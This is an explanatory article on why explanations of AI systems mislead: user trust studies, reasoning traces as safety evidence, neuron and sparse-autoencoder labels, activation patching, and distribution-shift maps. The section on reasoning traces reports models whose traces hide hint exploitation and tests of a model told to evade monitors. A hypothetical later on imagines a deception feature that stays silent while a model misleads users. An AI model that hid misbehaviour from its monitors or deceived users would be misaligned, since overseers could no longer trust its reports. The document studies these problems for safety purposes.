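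The table puts the three experiments on the same footing. Each entry gives the rate without the explanation, then the rate with it.

| Study | Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Reasoning trace | 60.4% → 75.0% | 54.2% → 54.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | One-sided explanation | 60.4% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 58.0% |
| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
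| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the uncertainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Reasons for the advice | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |

Every explanation that argued for the AI's answer raised acceptance of correct advice, and all but the reasoning trace also raised acceptance of wrong advice by 2 to 4 points, though none of these small increases is convincing by itself. The explanation of uncertainty lowered both rates. Most likely, explanations mainly change how willing people are to follow the AI's advice and do little to help them tell when it is wrong.

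The result on used cars could easily mislead a company that wants to justify adding explanations. Participants made about 3 percentage points more correct decisions with explanations than without, and this difference was statistically significant. But Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that people had become better at recognising bad advice. The system was right three times out of four, so following it more often was bound to help:

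$$0.75\times4.7-0.25\times2.3\approx2.9$$

If the system had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the gain would have been 1.2 points. If its accuracy had been below about one third, explanations would have made decisions worse. These calculations also treat every mistake as equally serious, which is rarely true in diagnosis or lending.

The same experiment found that people can treat a display as proof that advice is right even when it carries no information about that. Some participants saw the system's overall advice along with its separate assessments from the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who saw the assessments rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not. Seeing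 the assessments made people more likely to follow the advice only when the two agreed.

Faithfulness seems to have little effect on readers' trust, probably because they cannot see it. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single response trusted it equally whether or not its explanation was faithful. General warnings do not help much. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better across three kinds of task. Such information is more like the description of a program's data and performance that the FDA recommends giving doctors than like an explanation of each answer.

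### Reasoning traces as safety evidence

Developers also read traces to check whether a model is doing something it shouldn't, such as exceeding its instructions. A trace may reveal this before the model's actions do. In August 2026, OpenAI described monitoring as a long-standing and important part of how it develops models, and set out plans to expand the monitoring of traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on September 3, reports that the company monitors the full record of what such models do internally, including their traces, and every outside use in which Astra operates software tools.

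The overview acknowledges that Astra's traces are a less dependable guide to misbehaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, a longer safety document, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can work from its traces, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*. OpenAI adds that the finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its other evaluations. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their traces. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper that called traces a valuable but "fragile" safeguard.

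An incomplete trace can still help a developer detect misbehaviour. If a trace contains a plan to break a rule, the developer has good reason to investigate, even if other traces leave a lot out. A clean trace is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often traces reveal misbehaviour when it occurs. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks, that its trace reveals this 70% of the time, and that there are no false alarms. After a clean trace, the chance of misbehaviour is about 0.3%. If the trace reveals misbehaviour only 40% of the time, that chance is about 0.6%.

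The hint tests cannot show how often traces disclose real misbehaviour, and their results are mixed. Young's study is encouraging because traces mentioned hints that involved cheating more often than hints that involved social pressure. But the models that Chen and colleagues trained to exploit hints hardly ever mentioned them. Gema and colleagues gave transcripts to two monitoring models, with and without the traces. For the newer monitor, adding the trace improved detection only when the cue was in the user's message.

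A model can therefore receive fewer misbehaviour flags because it is safer or, if the monitor relies on its reasoning traces, because those traces reveal less. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is more convincing the better the monitor could detect misbehaviour from the models' actions alone.

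People outside OpenAI can't easily tell these explanations apart. Young, like Gema and colleagues, tested only open-weight models, whose full traces are readable. Researchers who see only a summary of a closed model's trace can't run the hint test on the trace, because it may mention a hint that the summary omits. To check OpenAI's account of Astra's traces, they would need the company to give them the full text.

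## Labels given to the internal features of language models

Anthropic's researchers had to look inside Claude to find out how it added 36 and 59, because its own explanation was wrong. The inside of a language model consists of numbers, which researchers often interpret by giving parts of the network labels, such as "song titles" or "the colour black". Each label is an explanation of what that part does and, like a heat map, can be plausible but wrong.

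### How researchers label a neuron

A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text the model processes. To label the neuron, researchers run many texts through the model, read the ten or so that activated the neuron most, and name whatever those texts have in common.

The same method works for a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. If $e$ is the list of activations for a sentence and $v$ the list of weights, the sentence's score is $v\cdot e$, the sum of each activation times its weight.

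In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried the method on BERT, an early language model from Google. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections and, for each collection separately, read the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the sentences from three of the collections suggested three different labels.

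| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | They report an event and begin with its date |
| Online novels | A character takes out an object |

The model was the same each time. A researcher who saw only the Quora questions would have had good reason to label the neuron "song titles".

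To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns for 82% of randomly chosen directions. The model is unlikely to use a random direction for anything in particular, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the neuron detects that pattern.

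### Why the most extreme examples mislead

Suppose someone tries to learn what "north" means by looking at the people who live furthest north in Italy. Most of them speak German. In Finland, the same method finds many speakers of Sámi languages. Both patterns are real, but neither is what "north" means. They arise because neighbours tend to share a language and each country has different people at its northern edge.

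In BERT, sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its activations. The sentences that score highest in any direction therefore often come from one part of the edge of a collection's region, where the sentences resemble each other. The label describes what those sentences share, but the highest-scoring sentences in another collection share something else.

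People's readiness to see patterns adds to the problem. One annotator found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, while another found 0.56. Unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many directions. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, although the illusion remained when the researchers removed them.

A label based on ten sentences from a collection of 164,246 may also not fit the neuron's weaker activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) tested labels both on randomly chosen text fragments and on mixtures that included top examples. The labels scored significantly lower on the random fragments alone, though the paper's proposed features still scored better than the alternatives.

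Some patterns hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. For 1.9% of word-neuron pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation in all four collections. A steady trend would occur by chance 1.7% of the time in a single collection, and almost never in all four. BERT therefore seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but the top ten sentences from one collection are a poor way to find them.

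### What a sparse autoencoder does

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now label the features found by a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a combination of a few features from a very large set. It calculates a list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and uses it to rebuild an approximate copy $\hat{x}$ of the activations. In a standard version, training minimises the average of

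$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,\qquad \hat{x}=Wz+b$$

where the first term penalises errors in the copy, the second penalises large or numerous feature strengths, and each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature.

Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept the model uses. The training formula does not require this, because it rewards only an accurate copy of the model's activations and a small number of active features.

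An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels and score them:

1. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a label.
2. Software marks words in other texts. In some texts, it marks words that activated the feature, and in others, words that did not.
3. A language model reads the label and judges which texts have the correct words marked.

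The score is an AUC for how well the label predicts which words activate the feature, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not measure whether the model uses the feature for anything.

### Good scores for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same score to features from random networks. The idea is similar to Adebayo and colleagues' test of heat maps. They trained autoencoders on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, and on versions of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. As a control, they also fed the trained models random numbers in place of each word, and the numbers changed every time the word appeared.

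Across model sizes, random networks scored much closer to trained networks than to the control. The paper charts the overall results and also gives scores for individual, randomly sampled features of the largest model. The table summarises ten features for each version, two from each of five layers between the first and layer 16.

| Version of the model | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
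| Trained | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Random weights, original word embeddings | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Ten features are too few to measure the difference between trained and random networks precisely. Still, a reader could not tell from a score of 0.9 which kind of network a feature came from.

The feature that scored 0.97, for example, came from a network with random weights and activated almost exclusively on the word "record". A language model begins by turning each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Random layers scramble that list, but in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still pick out the word. The label, which refers to the word "record", is accurate, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the model had learned something about records.

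A high score does not guarantee a sensible label. Another feature from the random network activated on the ends of words such as "undaunted" and "haunted". Its label, which described the letters "ol", often at the end of a word, still scored 0.93. Perhaps the mention of word endings was enough for the scoring model to choose the right texts.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different words. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different words that still fitted one label. Features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. The average score did not show this difference, and the researchers do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. The study covers only one family of models and uses one language model as labeller and judge, so the gap between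 trained and random networks might be wider elsewhere.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder but not the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. The researchers measured interpretability as the share of texts for which a language model correctly predicted whether the feature would activate. Features from this version scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for features from a normally trained autoencoder.

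That comparison slightly favors the critics, because a direction that stayed "close" could still move by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. A stricter version fixed at random how strongly each feature responded to different inputs, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. So the score can distinguish a severely restricted autoencoder from a normal one, but it hardly changes under the milder restriction.

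Korznikov and colleagues also ran a known-answer test, building the data themselves so that they knew the correct explanation in advance. They created artificial activations from 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Reproducing the data accurately therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features used to create it. The autoencoders mostly missed the rare features, which may matter most to someone looking for dangerous behaviour.

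Researchers still use the score as evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) introduces a language model designed to be easier to interpret, and reports a score of 0.866 for its neurons, compared with 0.565 for a small conventional model and 0.5 for guessing. To support the score, the paper cites research that found it agrees closely with human judgements of interpretability, which is a reason to think the labels are plausible. A comparison with a model of the same design but random weights would make it clearer whether the labels reflect something the model learned.

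### The dead salmon and a test against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with a standard method. They found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures so many places that activity in some will match the photographs by chance, and the neuroscientists had not corrected for this.

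*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of AI models has a similar problem. It proposes testing every finding against random versions of the same network. Researchers calculate a measure $T$ of how well their explanation fits the trained network, then repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with a fit at least as good as }T}{B+1}$$

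If 7 of 100 random networks did at least as well as the trained one, the p-value would be $8/101$, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

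The test partly supported an earlier finding that probes could read the location of a place from a language model's activations. In a small Pythia model, the embeddings of the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude before any layer had processed them. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added some knowledge of geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

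*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of test a low bar, because several conflicting explanations can pass it. In one of its examples, a tiny network copies its input to two internal units, A and B, and switches on its output if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only B. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change one unit at a time and watch the output.

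### Can an intervention give a false explanation?

Changing a model's internals seems to offer the strongest evidence about what a feature does, much as swapping the side markers on X-rays did for DeGrave and colleagues. The usual method is activation patching. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

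Patching can also change the activations along just one direction. If $a$ and $b$ are the component's activations for the two sentences and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the second run uses

$$b'=b+(v\cdot a-v\cdot b)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can produce the expected answer by a route the model does not normally use. Suppose a component has two units. The first differs between the sentences but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output, but it is zero for both sentences, so it is dormant. The activations are $a=(1,0)$ for the first sentence and $b=(-1,0)$ for the second. Replacing all of $b$ with $a$ leaves the second unit at zero, so the output stays the same. Now patch only along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

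$$b'=(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The second unit is now on, and this changes the output, although that unit did not distinguish the sentences. The unit that did distinguish them has no effect on the output. A researcher might mistakenly conclude from the change that the diagonal direction carries the information about the landmark.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching along the suspect direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer that contained it increased the preference by 8%, according to figures restated in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

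Makelov and colleagues accept that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel each other out, and that patching one direction could separate them. They find this unlikely because their results suggest that such directions exist in many layers. They do not reject patching altogether. For the same task, they found a direction elsewhere in the network that they consider genuine, and they supported this with further experiments on how the model used it.

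*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. It also attributes the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credits their paper with moving the field forward.

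*Whose Effect Is It?* later gave the objection some support by reporting that the direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place. A gap between the two effects is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove an illusion. Researchers also cannot rule out an illusion by checking that their patch made only a small change, because a patch along one direction never makes a larger change than the natural difference between the two sentences. Whichever side is right about the definition, the two-unit example shows that an intervention can control a model without revealing how the model normally works.

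### Decisions that may rest on a label

The harm from a wrong label depends on how it is used. To correct a false fact in a model, a developer might use patching to find where the fact is stored, then edit the weights there. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can also work through a dormant pathway, whether or not the fact was stored there, which could explain why earlier researchers found that edits worked even in the wrong layers. The corrected answer then seems to confirm the developer's explanation. But other research that Makelov and colleagues cite found that editing a fact often fails to change facts that should follow from it, so a developer who tested only the edited sentence could release a model that contradicts itself.

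Filtering is a safer use of a model's internal features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 Goodfire report on using autoencoder features to detect personal information in a live system at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. A company can test such a filter on messages it already knows contain personal information and on others it knows do not. If the filter catches the right messages, it hardly matters whether its features are labeled correctly.

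Safety claims are harder to check in this way. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that a feature labelled "deception" stayed inactive throughout testing, and treats this as a reason to release the model. The label may come from novels and news stories about liars, so the feature could respond to text about deception but stay inactive when the model itself misleads a user about computer code. As with a clean reasoning trace, the result is reassuring only if the feature usually activates when the model deceives.

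The developer could check this by training a model to deceive in known ways, in several kinds of task, and counting how often the feature activates. It could also suppress the feature to see whether the deception stops, and compare the result with suppressing random directions of the same strength. Without such results, the feature's inactivity should carry little weight in the decision to release the model, and the case for release would have to rest on tests of the model's behaviour.

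## An income gap explained by changing people's sex

Explanations of how two datasets differ can also mislead people, even when there is no model to explain. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses US census data to compare people on low incomes (the source) with people on high incomes (the target). An existing method explained the difference partly by turning men into women. This explanation was good by the usual measure, because it removed 87% of the distance between the two groups.

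### A map from one dataset to another

Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, define a shift explanation as a map $T$. This is a rule that moves each point in the source data so that the moved points, taken together, look like the target data. The simplest common rule moves every point by the difference between the two averages:

$$T(x)=x+(\mu_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{source}})$$

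If high earners are seven years older on average, this map makes every low earner seven years older.

The two datasets do not determine the map. For example, if the source contains the numbers 0 and 1 and the target contains 1 and 2, at least two maps fit perfectly.

| Map | 0 becomes | 1 becomes | Total distance moved | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
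| Move only the 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the numbers were two workers' wages before and after a pay review, the first map would mean that both workers got the same raise, and the second that one got a raise twice as large and the other got none. Only records that track each worker could show which happened.

Kulinski and Inouye choose between maps by optimal transport, which finds the map that reaches the target with the least total movement. They measure movement by squared distance, so optimal transport would add 1 to both numbers. With plain distance, the two maps would tie. The preference for the first map therefore comes from how the analyst chose to measure movement, and it is not evidence that both workers got a raise.

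There can also be infinitely many maps that fit. Kulinski and Inouye prove this for two round clouds of points of the same size and shape. After moving the first cloud onto the second, one can rotate it by any angle and it still matches. They defend optimal transport as an assumption of simplicity, like Occam's razor, and point out that it gives a single answer that software can compute quickly. Those are good reasons for choosing a description, but real populations don't have to change in the way that requires the least total movement.

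### Simpler maps and a score for them

Optimal transport can move every person differently, which leaves the reader with thousands of separate changes. Kulinski and Inouye therefore propose two simpler kinds of map:

- A *k-sparse map* changes at most $k$ features, such as age and schooling, and leaves the rest alone.
- A *k-cluster map* sorts the source data into $k$ clusters and moves everyone in a cluster by the same amount.

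To build a k-cluster map, the software uses optimal transport to pair each source person with a target person, then groups similar pairs into clusters. Within each cluster, it subtracts the source people's average from the target people's average and adds the difference to each source person's values.

A smaller $k$ makes a map easier to read, but usually makes it fit less well. Kulinski and Inouye measure the fit with a score called PercentExplained:

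$$\text{PE}(T)=1-\frac{W(T(P),Q)}{W(P,Q)}$$

$P$ is the source, $Q$ is the target, and $T(P)$ is the source after the map has moved it. $W$ is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the average squared distance between matched points in two datasets, using the matching that makes this average smallest. A map that changes nothing scores 0%, a perfect fit scores 100%, and a map that moves the data further from the target scores below 0%.

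In the example with 0 and 1, the distance starts at 1. Adding only 0.5 to each number leaves a distance of 0.25, so that map scores 75%. The two maps in the table both score 100%, although they describe different changes. "Explained" is used only in its narrow statistical sense, as when analysts say a line explains part of the variation in their data. Kulinski and Inouye also acknowledge that a score of 85% does not show what the missing 15% contains.

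### How men became women

In the census example, one cluster was mostly men. The k-cluster map subtracted 1 from that cluster's sex column, where 1 means male and 0 means female, so the men became women. Because everyone in a cluster gets the same change, the few women would become −1, which is not a valid value for sex.

This makes little sense as advice. Kulinski and Inouye used the same census collection and found that women were on average about 20 percentage points less likely than men to earn more than $50,000 a year.

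An invented example with four people shows how a map can fit well and still explain an income gap by changing people's sex. The low earners are a man with 10 years of schooling and a woman with 14. The high earners are a woman with 10 years and a man with 14. One map swaps the sexes and leaves schooling alone, and another keeps the sexes and changes each person's schooling by four years. Both fit perfectly. Optimal transport swaps the sexes because it minimizes total squared distance, and changing a person's sex adds $1^2=1$ while changing their schooling adds $4^2=16$.

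Counting schooling in decades is enough to switch the explanation from sex to education. Four years become 0.4, or 0.16 when squared, so changing schooling is a smaller shift than changing sex. Kulinski and Inouye warn that an explanation may mislead if the scales of the features do not match what the user expects.

Looking at women separately reveals the problem. Among the four people, the low-earning woman has 14 years of schooling and the high-earning woman has 10, a squared distance of 16. The swap turns the low-earning woman into a man with 14 years of schooling, which raises the squared distance to 17. The map therefore scores about −6% for women, although it scores 100% overall. In the census data, the gap was smaller, with 87% overall and 73.6% among women.

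Stein and colleagues add two measures. One is feasibility, the share of people in the source data for whom the map's changes are possible. In this example, they count a change of sex as impossible. The map was feasible for 75.5% of people, so it changed the sex of the other 24.5%.

An explanation is robust if a small change in the source data does not greatly change it. In a second census example, the map was feasible for 76.7% of people. When Stein and colleagues made a small change to the source data and recomputed the map, feasibility fell to 65.0%. One part of the explanation went from subtracting three years of age to subtracting six years and turning women into men. They give changing the recorded sex of 1% of people as an example of a small change, and ordinary recording errors could plausibly have a similar effect.

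### Scoring a map by its worst group

To fix the problem, Stein and colleagues divide both datasets into matching groups, such as men and women, and calculate PercentExplained for each. If $P_g$ and $Q_g$ are the source and target members of group $g$, the worst-group score is

$$\min_g\left[1-\frac{W(T(P_g),Q_g)}{W(P_g,Q_g)}\right]$$

The software searches for a map that makes this lowest score as high as possible, and it can also give some weight to the overall fit. In the opening census example, the score among women rose from 73.6% to 81.8%, while the overall score fell from 87% to 86.6%. The new map changed education and age instead of sex.

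The researchers then ran the method on four larger comparisons: low and high earners, benign and malignant breast tumours, toxic and non-toxic online comments, and photographs of different mammals. The table lists results for the ordinary k-cluster map first, then the group-aware one. Sensitivity is how much the mapped data change relative to how much the researchers changed the source data, so lower is better.

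| | Census incomes | Breast tumours | Online comments | Mammals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 24.9% → 24.3% | 85.4% → 84.5% | 12.7% → 6.2% | 4.5% → 12.3% |
| Worst-group score | 6.1% → 21.9% | 53.3% → 73.2% | 3.9% → 6.2% | −16.6% → −4.7% |
| Feasible | 84.7% → 100% | 58.5% → 58.5% | 57.5% → 61.8% | 21.0% → 48.6% |
| Average sensitivity | 78.2 → 66.5 | 436.6 → 251.9 | 1.6 → 1.4 | 19.7 → 18.2 |
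| Worst-case sensitivity | 312.6 → 298.3 | 325,675 → 349,550 | 17.2 → 17.4 | 24.2 → 17.8 |

The group-aware map improved the worst-group score in all four comparisons. For mammals, the ordinary map turned antelopes into porcupines by removing "horns" from the picture captions and adding "spiky". The group-aware map turned them into horses, which are also hoofed. But its worst-group score for mammals was negative, meaning it still moved one group away from its target.

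The paper describes the loss of overall fit as slight, but for online comments the score fell by half. It also claims that the method always makes explanations more feasible, but for tumours the feasibility figure did not change. Worst-case sensitivity, the highest value from 100 random changes to the source data, got worse for tumours and comments. Stein and colleagues attribute this to the choice of groups. Under either method, the mapped tumour data moved more than 300,000 times as much as the source data, so the details of that explanation are not reliable.

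The abstract of a workshop version by Stein and colleagues, also from 2023, reports gains of up to 20% in feasibility and 25% in robustness, compared with 28% and 42% in the longer paper.

### Why the same census data score 87% and 25%

The ordinary map scores 87% in the paper's opening figure but 24.9% in its table of results, although both compare low and high earners in the same census dataset. The paper does not explain this difference. The most likely reason is that the two examples represent people differently.

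The researchers describe the data in the opening figure as a subset, but don't specify which people or columns it includes. The results in the table come from 15,682 people and 10 clusters. The researchers turned each categorical answer, such as a type of job, into several yes-or-no columns, which brought the total to 35. They then scaled every column to run from 0 to 1.

Moving everyone in a cluster by the same amount works badly for yes-or-no columns. Suppose 10% of low earners and 30% of high earners have a degree, recorded as 0 or 1. To match the high earners, 20% of the low earners must move by 1, so the squared distance is 0.2. The best single shift adds 0.2 to everyone, which only reduces the squared distance to 0.16, a score of 20%. It also leaves each person with 0.2 or 1.2 of a degree. More clusters would help, but ten clusters can only partly adapt to 35 columns.

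A column such as age is much easier to match, because most people can move in the same direction. The paper's small examples describe changes of three or six years of age. If the paper's calculations used age in years, age would also have dominated the distance, because a ten-year difference counts 100 times as much as a change of sex. A map could then score well mainly by matching age.

This explanation is an inference, and a different selection of people could also have contributed. Either way, a policymaker who sees "87% explained" should ask which columns and units the analyst used. In the larger comparison, the ordinary map explained about a quarter of the distance, yet it still changed the sex of about 15% of people.

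### Reading the map as policy advice

Stein and colleagues suggest that explanations like these could help policymakers design better policies, or help a person understand how to increase their income. But the low and high earners in the comparison are different people, and nobody moved from one group to the other. If the map adds four years to a low earner's schooling, that is because software matched low earners with high earners who had studied longer.

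The map is not evidence that more schooling would raise that person's income, though it might. High earners might also have wealthier parents, better health or homes nearer to well-paid jobs, any of which could help explain both their schooling and their pay. A government could test a training programme's effect by offering places by lottery and comparing the later incomes of winners and losers. Kulinski and Inouye warn that readers may mistake their explanations for causal ones, and advise investigating further before making a decision.

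The group-aware map doesn't change anyone's sex, but it still changes people's ages, which no policy can do. In the robustness example, the map that made people three years younger counted as feasible as long as it didn't change their sex. The 100% feasibility in the table therefore means only that the map changed nobody's sex.

Requiring a map to keep everyone's sex the same could also hide a real cause of the income gap. If employers promote men over equally qualified women, sex is part of the reason some people earn more. The restricted map cannot show this, and a reader may attribute the whole gap to education and age. Feasibility measures whether a reader could act on an explanation, which is useful to know, but a feasible explanation can be false. Someone who discards every map that mentions sex, like a hospital that chooses heat maps by how sensible they look, is selecting explanations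 without checking whether they are true.

Kulinski and Inouye imagine a researcher planning a programme against gender inequality, who takes men as the source and women as the target and compares their age, education and income. With four clusters, the largest income gap appears among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where nearly 100% of the men have high incomes, compared with 38% of the women. Kulinski and Inouye suggest that this result would let the researcher focus the programme and act more quickly.

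That conclusion may be wrong because the software used income to form the clusters. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are high earners, the same 20-point gap as in the census data. Optimal transport favors pairings that require smaller changes, including changes in income, so it will tend to pair the 10 high-earning women with high-earning men. In a cluster of the 30 high-earning men and the women paired with them, 100% of the men and 33% of the women have high incomes.

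A drop of this size would appear even if the gap between men and women were the same at every age and level of education. The cluster's average age and schooling would then just describe high-earning men. The published figures are close enough to this pattern that it is a real possibility, although they don't prove it. The researcher could check by grouping people by age and education only, then comparing men's and women's incomes in each group. If the gap were just as wide among younger people or those without degrees, a programme limited to middle-aged graduates would miss many of the women it was meant to help.

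So far, this harm is hypothetical. Neither research team showed its maps to policymakers or measured what policymakers would conclude from them. Kulinski and Inouye considered testing interpretability with people too expensive and too dependent on context for their paper. Stein and colleagues end their paper by warning that plausible but wrong explanations create an "illusion of understanding", which could have serious consequences if people base policies on those explanations.

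### Changing proportions instead of people

Some newer methods avoid turning one person into another. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's average prediction changes when the data change, for example why a bank's model approves more loans than last year. The method leaves each person as they are and changes the proportions of different kinds of people. It might attribute part of the rise in approvals to a fall in the share of working applicants who earn less than $50,000. It uses Shapley values to divide the total change among several such shifts.

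In one example, a model's average predicted house price was $60,400 higher in high-income areas of California than in low-income areas. The method attributed more than half of this gap to two differences. More of the houses in high-income areas had over six rooms, and fewer of those large houses had more than one bedroom.

Bewley and colleagues compared their method with adapted versions of Kulinski and Inouye's maps on 250 shifts between US states and years. For each explanation, they changed one factor at a time and checked whether the model's average prediction changed as much as the explanation implied. The median correlation between the implied and actual changes, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.998 for their method, 0.875 for the k-cluster maps and 0.755 for the k-sparse maps.

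The comparison is less direct than it looks, because the researchers tested each method with its own kind of change. They changed the proportions of people to test their own method and moved data points to test the maps. A score of 0.998 means the explanation accurately predicts what the model would do if those proportions changed, but it doesn't show why the population changed. The original maps were also not designed to explain a model's predictions.

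There can still be several possible explanations. To explain a random forest that predicts whether breast tumours are malignant, the method tried each of the forest's 100 decision trees as a way to group the patients. It used the best tree, which left 0.4% of the change in predictions unexplained, compared with 31.2% for the worst. This rule is sensible, but another tree that groups the patients differently could fit almost as well.

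*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) also changes proportions, but looks for the smallest set of features that could account for a shift. Suppose that twice as large a share of the target as of the source is over 50. The method would count each source person over 50 twice as heavily, reduce the weight of the others, and check how well the reweighted source matches the target. If $S$ is the set of features that shifted and $Y$ is the outcome, the method assumes that

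$$P(\text{other features}\mid S,Y)=Q(\text{other features}\mid S,Y)$$

This means that, among people with the same outcome and the same values of the features in $S$, the remaining features are distributed the same way in both datasets. If many features changed independently, no small set will satisfy this condition. Even when one does, it may stand in for an unrecorded factor, such as parents' wealth.

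*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (2025) also uses optimal transport, but for a more modest goal. It aims to characterise the shift itself by explaining the distance between two datasets, and does not try to explain how a predictive model behaves.

### Differences described in words

Researchers can also ask a language model what distinguishes two datasets. Steinhardt's 2022 talk *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations* presented a language model trained for this task. Its descriptions were meant to let people tell which of two datasets a randomly drawn example came from. Researchers can therefore test a description's accuracy by showing it to people with some new examples and counting how often they choose the right dataset.

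Newer systems automate much of the check. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) compares collections of images from self-driving cars in two stages:

1. A model that can process both pictures and text examines 20 randomly chosen images from each collection, or information derived from them, and suggests ten differences. It does this three times with new samples.
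2. A second program scores each suggestion against the full collections, and the suggestion with the highest score becomes the explanation.

The second stage is necessary because samples of 20 are small. If 30% of the images in both collections show rain, the two samples will differ by five or more rainy images about one time in eight. A model looking for any difference would often find one like this, and "more rain" would sound plausible for driving data. Scoring that description against the full collections should show no difference, provided the program can recognise rain. But the second stage can't find a real difference that the first stage never suggested.

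*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a toolkit for analysing text data and compares it with a method that uses only language models. That method lists differences between pairs of documents, such as two chatbots' answers to the same question, then summarises or groups the most common ones. The models are instructed to describe each difference specifically enough for someone to recognise it from the description alone. A vague description such as "more thoughtful" would be hard to prove wrong, but a claim about how many answers end with a question can be checked by counting.

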